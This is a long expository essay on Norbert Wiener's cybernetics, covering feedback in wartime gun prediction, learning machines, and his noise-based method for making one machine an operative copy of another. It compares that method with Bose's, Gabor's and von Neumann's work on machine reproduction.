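# Norbert Wiener on self-reproducing machines and the political question of coordinating people and machines

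## Wiener, cybernetics and the idea of feedback

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he identified three points where cybernetics touches religious questions: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the coordination of machine and man. He thought engineers could already show that machines learn and reproduce. Coordination raised a different kind of question, about what people want machines for, which led him to discuss factories, armies and governments.

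Wiener was a child prodigy, the son of a Harvard professor of Slavic languages, and earned a Harvard doctorate at eighteen with a thesis in mathematical logic. He then studied at Cambridge with Bertrand Russell and G. H. Hardy. Early in his career, he developed a mathematical treatment of Brownian motion, the jittery path of a small particle struck by molecules. Nobody can predict such a path exactly, but a mathematician can say a good deal about all the paths the particle might take. Wiener applied this approach to engineering during the Second World War.

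### Gunner, gun and target

German air power at the start of the war led many scientists to work on improving anti-aircraft guns. Wiener (1948) explained in *Cybernetics* that an aircraft flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shell, so the gun had to point to where the two would meet, and the control apparatus had to calculate that position. Wiener took up the problem with the engineer Julian Bigelow. In 1940 he had already proposed a fast electronic computer that would run without human intervention, and he later remarked that both projects aimed "to usurp a specifically human function".

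The simplest forecast extends the aircraft's present course in a straight line, which works until the first shell bursts and the pilot swerves. A pilot who could swerve at will, with a good poker player's cunning, would defeat any predictor. But a violent turn makes him black out or breaks up the plane, the control surfaces take time to change the aircraft's course, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. Wiener and Bigelow therefore treated the flight path as a statistical series and looked for the calculation from its past values that minimized the forecast's mean squared error. Apparatus that followed a smooth curve very closely oscillated when the path departed slightly from smoothness, so the best predictor depended on how pilots actually flew.

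It also depended on the men at the gun, because a human gun-pointer usually formed part of the aiming system. The designers needed to describe him in the same mathematical terms as the gun, so they treated gunner, gun and aircraft as one system with messages running through it. By a message Wiener meant any sequence of measurable events spread out in time, whether wires, levers or nerves carry it. The historian Peter Galison argued in a 1994 essay, quoted in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025), that this calculation assumed a particular kind of enemy. The project disappointed as gunnery, but the idea that one theory could cover both the man and the machine lasted. Wiener reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special apparatus to predict curved flight, although the government used the mathematics for smoothing data.

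### Feedback, with numbers

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) defined feedback as control of a machine by its actual performance rather than its expected performance. The system measures the result of an action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. For example, a lift operator uses feedback if he opens the outer door only when a sensor reports that the lift has arrived. If he opened it because the lift ought to have arrived by now, a passenger could occasionally fall down an empty shaft.

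Suppose a gun points 10 degrees away from where it should, and at each step the apparatus measures the error and moves the gun by 1.2 times that amount. The first move is 12 degrees, which carries the gun 2 degrees too far. The second is 2.4 degrees back, which leaves it 0.4 degrees short. The error runs 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08, and soon nobody could notice it. If *k* is the strength of the correction, each new error equals (1 − *k*) times the old one, and everything depends on *k*:

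| Strength of correction, *k* | Error at successive steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08 |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 |

The error shrinks toward zero for any *k* between 0 and 2. A *k* of exactly 1 would remove it in one step, but only if the gun moved exactly as far as ordered. Real guns do not, and feedback corrects for the difference. Wiener pointed out that cold or sandy grease makes a gun sluggish. If the grease halves every movement, a *k* of 1.2 acts like one of 0.6, and the error still shrinks, from 10 degrees to 4, then 1.6, then 0.64. Without feedback, the same gun ordered to turn 10 degrees would turn 5 and stop.

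Wiener also gave the general result for a continuous system. If a motor multiplies its input by *A*, and feedback subtracts a fraction λ of the motor's output from that input, the whole system multiplies its input by *A*/(1 + λ*A*). With *A* = 10 and λ = 1, this is about 0.91. Halving the motor's amplification to *A* = 5 lowers it only to about 0.83.

All of this is negative feedback, in which the correction opposes the error, whereas positive feedback adds to it. Negative feedback can still be unstable. In the last row of the table, every push is in the right direction but too big, so the gun swings more and more wildly. Wiener's own example was a ship's steering engine whose rudder overshoots further each time until the mechanism breaks down. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) credits Wiener with linking negative feedback to control and positive feedback to instability, which is correct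 but incomplete.

### From the pencil to the 1943 paper

Wiener and Bigelow suspected that people move their limbs in the same way. When someone picks up a pencil, the nervous system receives signals about how far the hand still has to go, and the movement reduces that distance without the person choosing which muscles to contract. If so, some patients should have excessive feedback, which would make them overshoot the pencil and swing back and forth. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist then at Harvard Medical School, whether such patients existed. Wiener recalled that Rosenblueth immediately said yes, that doctors called the condition purpose tremor, and that it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum. Too little feedback occurs in tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis that destroys the nerves carrying signals about the position of the legs, so that the patient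 has to watch his feet to walk.

One matching disease was encouraging but weak evidence, and the collaborators turned to experiments. In 1946 Wiener and Rosenblueth recorded the rhythmic contractions of a loaded thigh muscle in cats and tried to calculate the rhythm with methods engineers used for oscillating control systems. They calculated a rate of about 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly fell between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, but he and Rosenblueth held off publishing until they had repeated the work.

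By then the three men had set out the general idea in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943). According to *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018), they divided behaviour into passive and active, active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, and purposeful behaviour into kinds with and without feedback. Behaviour with feedback could be predictive, like a duck hunter aiming at where the bird will be, or non-predictive, like a thermostat reacting to the room's current temperature. They used "teleological", the philosophers' term for explanation by ends, only for purposeful behaviour with feedback. On this view, an observer can identify purpose in what a system does without first settling whether it has a mind.

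According to the same account, the three also held that all purposeful behaviour can be considered to require negative feedback. It is hard to see what could then belong in their class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Still, the paper gave Wiener a single vocabulary for the goals of machines and animals, which he used for the rest of his life.

### Homeostasis and learning

Feedback also controls involuntary processes. In homeostasis, feedback keeps a system's vital conditions within limits, as the body constantly does for temperature, blood pressure, the acidity of the blood and much else. The limits are narrow. Wiener noted that a change of half a degree centigrade in body temperature is generally a sign of illness, and that a lasting change of five degrees is hardly survivable. These feedbacks work more slowly than those that guide a hand, and hormones rather than nerves carry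 many of their messages.

A thermostat always corrects the temperature in the same way. Wiener reserved the word "learning" for systems that change how they respond. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he described a system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some rule. The system learns if it adjusts that rule to score better under a criterion of merit. His standard example was the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. The program rates each legal move by a weighted sum of considerations, such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, and plays the move with the highest total. It learns by periodically going back over past games, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and working out new weights that fit the results better.

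Wiener reported in 1961 that the program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of this. Three years later he wrote, a little more guardedly, that it learns "or at least appears to learn". He saw the same two levels in his wartime predictor, where a long record of many flights determines the rule and the recent path of one aircraft supplies the input. Samuel's program could revise its weights, but it could not replace winning, the criterion Samuel had given it, with another.

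### The books

Wiener and his colleagues settled on the name "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947. It comes from the Greek for steersman, as does the word "governor", and it honours James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on the governors that regulate steam engines. Wiener later learned that the physicist Ampère had already used the word in the nineteenth century, for political science.

*Cybernetics* followed in 1948. The book, much of it mathematical, combined the wartime statistics, the theory of feedback and the comparison of nervous systems with computers, and it opened and closed with remarks on society. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, attributes to Wiener the view that cybernetic principles could explain and steer whole societies and civilisations. He can fairly be credited with the view that they could explain societies, which he described as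 systems held together by communication, but "steer" is much too strong. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener called his friends' hopes for a cybernetic cure of social ills false, partly because social statistics cover too short a period of stable conditions.

*The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) presented the argument to general readers without the mathematics. It argued that one can understand a society only through its messages and means of communication, and that a growing share of those messages would pass to, from and between machines. Wiener saw giving an order to a machine and giving an order to a person as the same kind of act. In both cases, the sender needs some signal that the order has arrived and taken effect. The revised edition of 1954 gave more space to physics, especially entropy, the measure of disorder that tends to rise in any closed system. It describes living things and feedback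 machines as pockets where order increases for a while.

Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* dealt with the moral and technical consequences of automation. The second edition of *Cybernetics*, published in 1961, added two chapters, one on machines that learn and reproduce themselves and the other on brain waves and self-organising systems. The first is the more surprising, because Wiener now claimed to have a practical method by which one electrical device could shape another into its working equivalent. He wrote in the new preface that the automata he had barely forecast in 1948 had "come into their own", along with their social dangers.

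### Three points, one of them normative

*God and Golem, Inc.* grew out of lectures at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar at Royaumont, near Paris, that summer. Its first two topics are machines that learn and machines that reproduce, which Wiener regarded as complementary. An individual learns during its life, while a species learns over generations through natural selection acting on what reproduction passes down. Both abilities had long seemed unique to living things, and in religious tradition only God could make a creature in his own image. Wiener offered machines with these abilities as limited analogies that might help clarify the religious ideas, not as models of biology or of creation.

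Coordination covers the relations between machines and living beings, and systems that contain both. Wiener called this topic normative and, more specifically, ethical, and he warned that it held some of the most important moral traps his generation would face. He gave little argument for the label at that point, but one follows from his definition of learning. An engineer can measure whether a machine improves at checkers because the rules define winning. A factory or an army with machines in it has no such rules, so someone has to decide what counts as doing well, and for whom, which can't be determined by measuring the machines.

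Wiener usually called such questions "ethical", "moral" or "social". It is mostly later readers who call them "political", though he sometimes used the word himself. In 1948 he complained that union officials were unprepared for the "larger political, technical, sociological" questions on which the existence of labour depended. The word fits what he wrote because he dealt with disputes about who holds power and who may refuse it. He expected automatic machinery to devalue routine brainwork as the steam shovel had devalued digging, and he thought the remedy was a society with values other than buying and selling, which would take planning and struggle. In an open letter of January 1947, included in the 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he refused to help an aircraft company's researcher with guided missiles. The 1950 edition of that book ended with an attack on teachers' loyalty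 oaths and congressional committees.

Readers who know only the revised text miss some of this. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to the 1989 reprint, judged the 1954 edition "more philosophical and less political" than the original and found most of the closing criticism of America gone. He suspected that a publisher in the McCarthy years would have preferred it that way, and that Wiener, busy with other projects, took little interest in the revision. Heims was guessing about motives, but the 1950 pages he reprinted show what was cut.

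## How Wiener's machine copies another machine

Wiener described his copying method twice, for engineers in chapter IX of the 1961 *Cybernetics* and for general readers in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he warned them that the explanation would be difficult. John von Neumann had already shown that a machine can in principle be complicated enough to reproduce itself. Wiener wanted an actual procedure, and he worked one out for transducers, a large class of machines that turn an incoming message into an outgoing one. A transducer's output at any moment depends only on its input up to that moment. Hearing aids and Wiener's wartime predictor are both transducers.

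### What counts as a copy

Wiener distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like its original, from an operative image, which does what the original does, whether or not it looks like it. In the Greek story, Pygmalion's statue was a pictorial image of the woman he imagined, and it became an operative one when the gods brought it to life. A reproducing lathe can follow a model gunstock and cut another of the same shape, but the copy works as a gunstock only because a gunstock's function is very simple. An electric circuit has a more complicated function, yet a press that prints a picture of a circuit in metallic ink can produce a working circuit.

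An electronic adding machine can replace one with brass wheels, and a clerk who sees only the sums will not notice. Wiener thought this likeness in function was deeper than likeness in structure. Function is also easier to copy, because the copier never has to open the original.

The original machine is a black box, Wiener's term for an apparatus that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input, though the engineer may know nothing about how it does so. A white box also performs a definite operation, but an engineer has built it to a known plan. Copying a black box means finding a combination of white boxes that gives the same output for every input.

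Two ordinary electrical operations are enough to combine the white boxes. A potentiometer, the adjustable resistor behind a volume knob, multiplies a box's output by a constant, with a transformer's help where necessary. Connecting several outputs in series adds them. The copy is therefore a weighted sum of white boxes, and only the weights remain to be found.

### Sine waves and noise

Engineers already knew how to find out what a linear circuit does. Such a circuit's response to two inputs added together is the sum of its responses to each alone. If a sine wave goes in, a sine wave of the same frequency comes out, changed only in size and timing. An engineer can measure these two changes at every frequency and then predict the output for any ordinary message, because such a message is a sum of sine waves.

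This fails for a circuit that squares its input. A sine wave at 3 cycles per second produces a constant voltage and a wave at 6, and one at 5 produces a constant voltage and a wave at 10. If the two waves go in together, the output also contains waves at 2 and 8 cycles per second, the difference and sum of the two frequencies, which appeared in neither separate test. Rectifiers and voltage limiters cause a similar problem. Wiener added that no real circuit is exactly linear, though some are closer than others.

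When Wiener arrived at MIT around 1920, engineers were trying to extend impedance, a linear concept, to nonlinear apparatus. He compared the result to the last days of Ptolemaic astronomy, with correction piled on correction. He traced the difficulty to sine waves. A circuit whose behavior stays the same over time calls for test signals that keep their form when shifted in time, as sine waves do. Random motion also does this, because shifting the whole collection of possible random paths gives the same collection again. Sine waves have the further advantage that adding two of the same frequency gives another of that frequency, but this helps only if the circuit does nothing but add. Once a circuit multiplies, random signals are easier to work with.

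He chose shot-effect noise as the random signal. An electric current consists of separate electrons that arrive at irregular times, so it fluctuates slightly around its average. An amplifier can turn these fluctuations into a steady hiss with equal strength at all frequencies, which engineers now usually call white noise. Telephone engineers regarded it as a nuisance, but instrument makers sold generators that produced it on purpose.

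Wiener argued that noise can stand in for every other input. In any finite stretch of time, there is a tiny chance that the noise will match any given message as closely as one likes. He concluded that if we know how a box responds to noise, we know how it responds to any input. He also thought of noise as the input with the least information, so any pattern in the output must come from the box.

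Nobody could wait for the noise to imitate a particular tune, so the method uses averages over all possible noise inputs. To define such an average, Wiener's *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory* (1958), a course of lectures that his MIT colleagues taped and transcribed, starts from Brownian motion, which results from adding up the noise over time. The movements in separate intervals are independent, and each follows a bell-shaped (normal) distribution whose variance equals the length of the interval.

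He then sorted the paths into groups and gave each group a piece of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. The first sorting depends only on whether the path is above or below its starting point halfway through and at the end. His integrals work out to 3/8 for paths below both times, 3/8 for paths above both times, and 1/8 for each of the two groups that are above at one time and below at the other. The next sorting uses four times and four ranges of height, which makes 256 groups, and the one after that uses eight of each, which makes nearly 17 million. As the groups get finer, each point on the line comes to represent a single continuous path, apart from exceptions with a total length of zero. An average over all possible inputs is then an ordinary integral from 0 to 1.

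### The method step by step

The engineer first connects one noise generator to the black box and all the white boxes, so that every box receives the same noise, *x*(*t*), where *t* is time. The black box's output is *y*(*t*).

The white boxes need some way to take account of the past, because *y* may depend on everything that has come in so far. Wiener summarised the past by a list of numbers called Laguerre coefficients. Each is a weighted sum of past inputs:

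*u*ₙ(*t*) = ∫₀^∞ *x*(*t* − τ) ψₙ(τ) dτ, where ψₙ(τ) = e^(−τ/2) *L*ₙ(τ)

Here τ is how long ago the input arrived, ψₙ(τ) is the weight it receives, and *L*ₙ is the *n*th Laguerre polynomial. The first three are *L*₀ = 1, *L*₁ = 1 − τ and *L*₂ = 1 − 2τ + τ²/2. So *u*₀ adds up the past input with steadily less weight on older parts. The coefficient *u*₁ gives positive weight to input from the last unit of time and negative weight to anything older, so it shows whether the input has recently gone up or down. The infinite list of coefficients determines the past input, and the first few give a rough summary of it.

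Amar Bose (1956) gives the clearest engineering account of this in his MIT doctoral research, *A Theory of Nonlinear Systems*. He describes a ladder of coils and condensers with a row of output terminals. When a signal enters the ladder, the voltage at each pair of terminals always equals one of the Laguerre coefficients. Bose also shows that when the signal is shot noise, the coefficients are statistically independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. The engineer can adjust the noise level to make that variance 1.

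At this point the black box's output is some unknown function of *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, all taken at the same moment. The next step is to build that function out of standard pieces, the normalised Hermite polynomials:

*h*₀(*u*) = 1, *h*₁(*u*) = *u*, *h*₂(*u*) = (*u*² − 1)/√2, *h*₃(*u*) = (*u*³ − 3*u*)/√6, ...

Each white box multiplies together one of these polynomials for each Laguerre coefficient. One box might compute *h*₂(*u*₀) times *h*₁(*u*₁), and another just *u*₀. This requires a device that multiplies voltages, which was hard to build. One solution used a component that squares its input, because *ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*²)/2. To multiply 3 by 5, the circuit squares 8, 3 and 5 to get 64, 9 and 25, subtracts the last two from the first, and halves the remaining 30.

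The Hermite polynomials look arbitrary, but they have two properties that make the method work. If *W*ⱼ(*t*) is the output of white box number *j*, then under noise the average of *W*ⱼ² is 1, and the average of *W*ⱼ times the output of any other white box is 0. Mathematicians call such a set orthonormal. The approximation to the black box is

*y*(*t*) ≈ *a*₁*W*₁(*t*) + *a*₂*W*₂(*t*) + ... + *a*_N *W*_N(*t*)

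where *N* is the number of white boxes and *a*ⱼ is the weight of box *j*. Multiply both sides by one particular *W*ⱼ and take the average. Every term on the right disappears except the one with *W*ⱼ², which leaves

*a*ⱼ = average of *y*(*t*)*W*ⱼ(*t*) = lim (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *y*(*t*)*W*ⱼ(*t*) d*t*, as *T* → ∞

where *T* is the length of the run. To find the weight of a white box, the engineer only has to multiply its output by the black box's output and average the result. He can do this for one white box at a time or for all of them at once, since no weight depends on any of the others.

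The formula replaces an average over all possible noise inputs with an average over time in a single run. Wiener justified this by the ergodic theorem, under which the average of a shot-noise quantity over one very long run equals its average over all possible runs, except for a set of runs with total probability zero. He conceded that this falls short of theoretical certainty but thought the difference had no practical importance. The time average is also easy to take with a condenser, whose voltage is proportional to the total charge that has flowed into it.

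So far the engineer has read numbers off a dial. In the last step, the apparatus uses each measured average to set the potentiometer of the corresponding white box. Wiener thought this step much easier than the rest of the process. Liu (2023) suggests relays and stepping motors for it in *Cybernetic artificial intelligence*, an essay that reconstructs the method in modern notation. Once the potentiometers settle, the combined white boxes are an operative image of the black box, made without anyone finding out how the black box works or adjusting the potentiometers by hand.

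(Readers who consult Liu should know that he uses unnormalised Hermite polynomials and leaves out the division they require. For the second-degree polynomial, his formula gives a weight eight times too large.)

### A worked example

Suppose the black box responds to only one Laguerre coefficient, *u*, and its output is *y* = 3*u* + *u*². The engineer does not know this. He has three white boxes, whose outputs are 1, *u* and (*u*² − 1)/√2.

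The averages need a few facts about a normal variable with variance 1. Its odd powers average zero and its square averages 1. For even powers, Wiener's lectures give the neat rule that the average of *u*ⁿ equals the number of ways of sorting *n* things into pairs. Four things can form pairs in three ways, so *u*⁴ averages 3. With these values, the measured averages come out as follows:

| White box | Average of its output times *y* | What it adds to the copy |
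|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *u* | 3 | 3*u* |
| (*u*² − 1)/√2 | √2 | *u*² − 1 |

The last column adds up to 3*u* + *u*², which is exactly the black box.

Suppose the engineer has to leave out the third white box. The output of the black box has a variance of 11, of which the second white box supplies 3² = 9 and the third supplies (√2)² = 2. The remaining copy, 1 + 3*u*, therefore has a mean squared error of 2. No other copy made from the first two white boxes has a smaller error, and the engineer does not have to measure anything again. This would not work with ordinary powers of *u* in place of Hermite polynomials. The original would then be 0 + 3*u* + *u*², and removing the last term would leave 3*u*, with a mean squared error of 3.

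The averages take many readings to settle. After 100 independent readings, the estimate of √2 (about 1.41) would typically be off by 0.9, making it nearly useless. After 10,000, it would typically be off by 0.09.

A more serious problem is that an approximate copy can be fairly good on noise but badly wrong on other inputs. Bose put Wiener's principle in a strong form, that two systems with the same response to shot noise have the same response to any input. This is true of exact copies of well-behaved systems, but the copy 1 + 3*u* is only approximate. If a signal drives *u* up to 5, the original gives 40 and the copy gives 16. Noise produces a value that high less than once in a million independent readings, so the error hardly affected the averages. Wiener's method finds the best copy for noise, and a user who cares about another kind of input may prefer a different one.

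### A machine sent as a message

Anyone who has the same three white boxes can rebuild the black box in the example from just the numbers 1, 3 and √2, which could be sent by telegram. Wiener emphasized that a machine may generate a message, and the message may generate another machine. He compared this to the saying that a hen is an egg's way of making another egg.

He then extended the idea to people. He wrote that it was "conceptually possible for a human being to be sent over a telegraph line", a thought he had toyed with before. He added that the difficulties were far beyond his ingenuity, and that he did not want to embarrass the railroads by bringing in the telephone company as a competitor. He thought the idea might remain impracticable for as long as the human race exists. For simpler machines, he considered it entirely achievable, since he was proposing to do exactly that with transducers.

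Wiener did not claim that his method, or any known extension of it, would work on a person. He offered no way to measure a person, and people violate several of the conditions the method depends on.

### What the black box has to be like

The black box must be stable, which for Wiener meant that it does not break into oscillation by itself. It must also be time-invariant, so that delaying the input by fifteen minutes only delays the output by fifteen minutes. If the box wears out or warms up during the test, the averages will mix its behavior at different times. The method also assumes that past input determines the output. If the box adds random noise, the averages can recover its typical response but not the noise.

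Bose added the condition that the influence of past inputs must fade, so that inputs older than some finite age make almost no difference to the present output. This is necessary because the Laguerre weights shrink exponentially with age, and a finite number of them cannot capture very old inputs.

A relay that switches on and stays on until somebody resets it fails this test, because a pulse from last year may determine what it does today. A digital computer with a permanent store fails for the same reason, as does a machine that keeps what it learns, such as Samuel's checkers program. The method can copy how the program plays at a given moment, but not its ability to keep improving. People also fail the test, since they remember things for decades and change as they get older.

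Finally, the engineer has to be able to feed noise into the box, so he cannot use the method on a machine that he can only watch. Inputs from elsewhere will generally lack the statistics of shot noise, and then the white boxes stop being orthogonal. In the example above, suppose that *u* averaged 1 rather than 0, with the same variance. The average of *y* times the first white box would be 5, not 1, because 3*u* would contribute 3 instead of 0 and *u*² would contribute 2 instead of 1.

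### How many white boxes it takes

One Laguerre coefficient and three white boxes make for an easy example. Real black boxes may depend on many features of the past, and the white boxes have to cover every combination of them. With two coefficients and polynomials up to the second degree, six are enough: 1, *u*₀, *u*₁, *h*₂(*u*₀), *h*₂(*u*₁) and *u*₀*u*₁. In general, *s* coefficients up to total degree *d* require (*s* + *d*)!/(*s*! *d*!) white boxes, which grows quickly:

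| Laguerre coefficients | Up to degree 2 | Up to degree 3 | Up to degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 21 | 56 | 252 |
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 3,003 |
| 20 | 231 | 1,771 | 53,130 |

Bose's count requires more white boxes because he let the degree of each coefficient's polynomial take *n* values independently of the others. For *s* coefficients, this requires *n*ˢ white boxes, which is more than a million for ten coefficients and degrees 0 to 3. Almost all of these boxes need multipliers, and he considered the number of multipliers the main obstacle to using the method. In 1956 he judged the method "of greater theoretical than practical interest".

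The Laguerre functions can make matters worse because most of their energy lies near zero frequency. Jordan pointed this out in *Statistical Communication Theory*, a report from the same MIT laboratory, and did not expect the functions to represent a random signal efficiently if most of its energy lay elsewhere. An engineer can speed the functions up or slow them down to suit the problem, but Bose knew of no simple procedure for choosing the best speed.

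Bose also complained that an earlier form of the method may need a great many polynomials to copy a simple linear circuit. In that version, a bell-shaped factor multiplies the whole sum of polynomials, and the polynomials first have to cancel it. Wiener's 1961 description has no such factor and needs only first-degree terms for a linear circuit.

Wiener knew that his method needed many multipliers and that they were expensive. He hoped that invention would bring the price down, and in any case he thought that "expense is not a consideration of the same order as possibility". That is a fair answer for what he called an existence proof, which only has to show that such a machine could exist. The expense would still be a practical problem for an engineer who needed 53,130 white boxes.

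### Bose's cells

Bose thought engineers had learned something useful from the theory even if they never built the apparatus. The theory shows that any system of this kind is equivalent to a linear network that summarises past inputs, followed by a nonlinear circuit with no memory. A copy can therefore keep memory and nonlinearity separate, however thoroughly the original device mixes them.

Bose kept the Laguerre network but replaced the Hermite polynomials with a much simpler scheme, dividing the range of each Laguerre coefficient into intervals. Every combination of intervals forms a cell, and at any moment the input's recent past falls into exactly one cell. The apparatus records the average output of the black box for each cell. The copy then works as what we would now call a lookup table, identifying the current cell and giving the recorded average.

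The cells do not overlap, so the product of two different cell functions is zero for any input. The engineer therefore no longer needs shot noise and can use whatever signals the machine will actually receive. He can also give errors more weight at some times than at others, for example by counting them only while a radar pulse is present. Since each cell is either on or off, simple switching circuits can replace the multipliers.

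For smooth black boxes, the cells are less efficient. In the earlier example, *y* = 3*u* + *u*², two cells divided at *u* = 0 account for about 5.7 of the 11 units of variance, whereas Wiener's first two white boxes account for 9. Matching that takes four cells, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. But if the black box is a switch that gives +1 when *u* is positive and −1 when it is negative, two cells copy it perfectly, while Hermite polynomials up to the fifth degree capture only 79 per cent of the variance. With either approach, the number of white boxes or cells still grows explosively. Ten coefficients with four intervals each make 1,048,576 cells, and the apparatus has to run until the input has fallen into each cell often enough to give a reliable average.

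Bose was more interested in designing new machines than in copying existing ones. To remove static from a radio signal, for example, an engineer can record the clean signal at the transmitter and the noisy one at the receiver, then run the copying procedure with the clean recording in place of the black box's output. The result is the best filter that the available cells can form. The procedure learns this filter from examples, so no machine that turns the noisy signal into the clean one has to exist beforehand.

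### Gabor's machine

Dennis Gabor and his collaborators in London built the device that came closest to Wiener's description. Gabor was a physicist at Imperial College who later won the Nobel Prize for inventing holography. Their paper, *A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator which optimizes itself* (Gabor, Wilby and Woodcock, 1961), describes an analogue computer that took in 18 quantities, such as the last 18 values of a fluctuating signal. The computer combined them into a polynomial of 94 terms, each with an adjustable coefficient, and produced a result in about two thousandths of a second.

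Gabor's machine found its coefficients by trial and error. The operators fed it a recording of the input long enough to be representative, and a training device compared the output with a target. After each run, the device adjusted one coefficient, using a strategy that reduced the mean squared error from run to run. A single pass through all the coefficients therefore took at least 94 runs. This was slower than measuring every weight at once, but the machine did not need shot noise or orthogonal white boxes, and it could learn from whatever inputs its operators had recorded.

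The machine became a filter when its target was the clean version of a noisy signal, and a predictor when its target was a later value of the same signal. To copy an unknown mechanism, the operators fed the machine the mechanism's input and used the mechanism's output as the target. The machine would then, in the words of Gabor and his colleagues, "make itself into a model of the device". The operators could read the mechanism's behaviour from the machine's final settings, as far as 94 terms could express it.

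A complete second-degree polynomial in 18 quantities has 190 terms, about twice as many as the machine could compute, so its builders had to choose which combinations to include. The machine could not learn a relationship that depended on a combination they had left out.

The machine needed 80 multipliers of a new type, which used the force between magnetic coils acting on a crystal. Wiener had read about them in the printed version of Gabor's 1959 inaugural lecture, where Gabor claimed they would work up to about 1,000 cycles per second. Wiener complained that the lecture did not give their accuracy, and he was waiting "very eagerly" to find out. Gabor and colleagues answered him in July 1961, reporting more than 1,000 multiplications per second with an error of half a per cent or less, as well as a few first test applications. Engineers had already discussed the machine in London on 6 December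 1960 and at a meeting in Manchester, according to *Discussion on 'A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator'* (1961).

It is less clear whether Wiener built his own apparatus. In 1961 he wrote that "what we have succeeded in doing is to make a white box" that could take on the behaviour of any nonlinear transducer. But in the surrounding pages he gives no measurements, names no black box that anyone had copied, and argues only that all the necessary parts exist. Three years later, he told readers that they could not buy the white boxes ready-made from an electrical supplier, although someone could assemble them to precise specifications. He also thought that Gabor's less rigid way of making a machine reproduce itself was more likely than his own to resemble what happens in living things.

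## Whether copying behaviour counts as reproduction

Wiener concluded that a machine can make another machine in its own image. He offered the white-box method as an existence proof, so he did not have to claim that it was the only method or the best. He made a weaker claim about biology, that mechanical and biological reproduction are parallel processes with similar results and that an account of one may suggest ideas about the other.

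The method does yield a device that behaves approximately like the original. Whether the original has thereby reproduced is less clear.

### What the original contributes

Before the copying starts, the engineer already has the black box, a full set of white boxes, a noise generator, multipliers, averaging circuits and some means of turning the potentiometers. The copying changes only the positions of the potentiometers. This turns a general-purpose machine into a particular one, but it does not create an additional machine.

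Wiener wrote that the black box had, by its own operation, transferred its pattern of action to a white box that could have taken on any pattern. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, objects that the behaviour plays no active part in its own reproduction, because additional circuits do the copying. The black box only responds to noise, and it would respond in the same way if nobody were recording the result.

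A gene does not copy itself either. Enzymes copy it, and a strand of DNA is about as passive in the process as Wiener's black box. But a cell's DNA also specifies those enzymes, so the genes indirectly bring about their own copying. If the black box is a hearing aid, nothing in its behaviour specifies the noise generator or multipliers used to copy it.

The copying apparatus can copy a great many machines, but it cannot copy itself. If an engineer used it as the black box, the method would fail because the potentiometers stay where the apparatus sets them. This gives the apparatus a permanent memory, and the method cannot copy a machine that has one.

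Wiener conceded that the first copy resembles its original only in what it does. He added that the next round of copying preserves the structure too, since a copy of a white-box assembly is another white-box assembly with the same settings. That is true, but the blank assembly already had that structure, and only the settings passed from one machine to the other. If the engineer made the second copy out of Bose's cells instead, it would behave much like the first but have a quite different structure.

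The settings do pass unchanged from one copy to the next. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example lacks the third white box, so his first copy is 1 + 3*u*. If he copies this copy, the averages are 1 and 3, and he gets 1 + 3*u* again. The first copy loses whatever the white boxes cannot represent, and only measurement errors and imperfect parts can change later copies.

### Von Neumann's automaton

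John von Neumann started from a different puzzle. Living things make others as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution they have produced more complicated ones, but machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it needs a complete description of the part as well as the equipment to make it.

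Von Neumann's solution appears in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death and which includes lectures from 1949. Von Neumann imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of elementary parts. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who had heard an earlier version. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, one organ that welds parts together and another that cuts them apart. The automaton tests whatever bumps into it to identify the part. For example, a girder carries no signal, and a muscle shortens.

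Von Neumann warned that a poor choice of parts could undermine an explanation of self-reproduction. If the parts are as capable as living organisms, the theorist has assumed what he wanted to explain. If they are atoms, he gets stuck on chemistry before he reaches any question about organisation.

The automaton has four components:

- The constructor, *A*, reads the description of any machine *X* and builds *X* from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
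- The copier, *B*, takes one description and produces two.
- The controller, *C*, switches on *B* and then *A*. It then attaches the remaining description to the new machine and cuts the two loose.
- The description, φ(*X*), is a chain of girders. A side piece at a joint stands for 1, and a joint without one stands for 0.

Now let *X* be *A* + *B* + *C*, so that the automaton carries a description of its own machinery. Reproduction then goes as follows:

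| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | (*A* + *B* + *C*) + φ |
| *B* copies the description | (*A* + *B* + *C*) + φ + φ |
| *A* builds from one copy | (*A* + *B* + *C*) + (*A* + *B* + *C*) + φ |
| *C* attaches the other copy to the new machine | (*A* + *B* + *C*) and (*A* + *B* + *C*) + φ |

The offspring is complete, but the parent has lost its description and cannot reproduce again. Burks pointed out that this is easy to fix by having *B* make three copies of the description instead of two, so that both machines end up with one.

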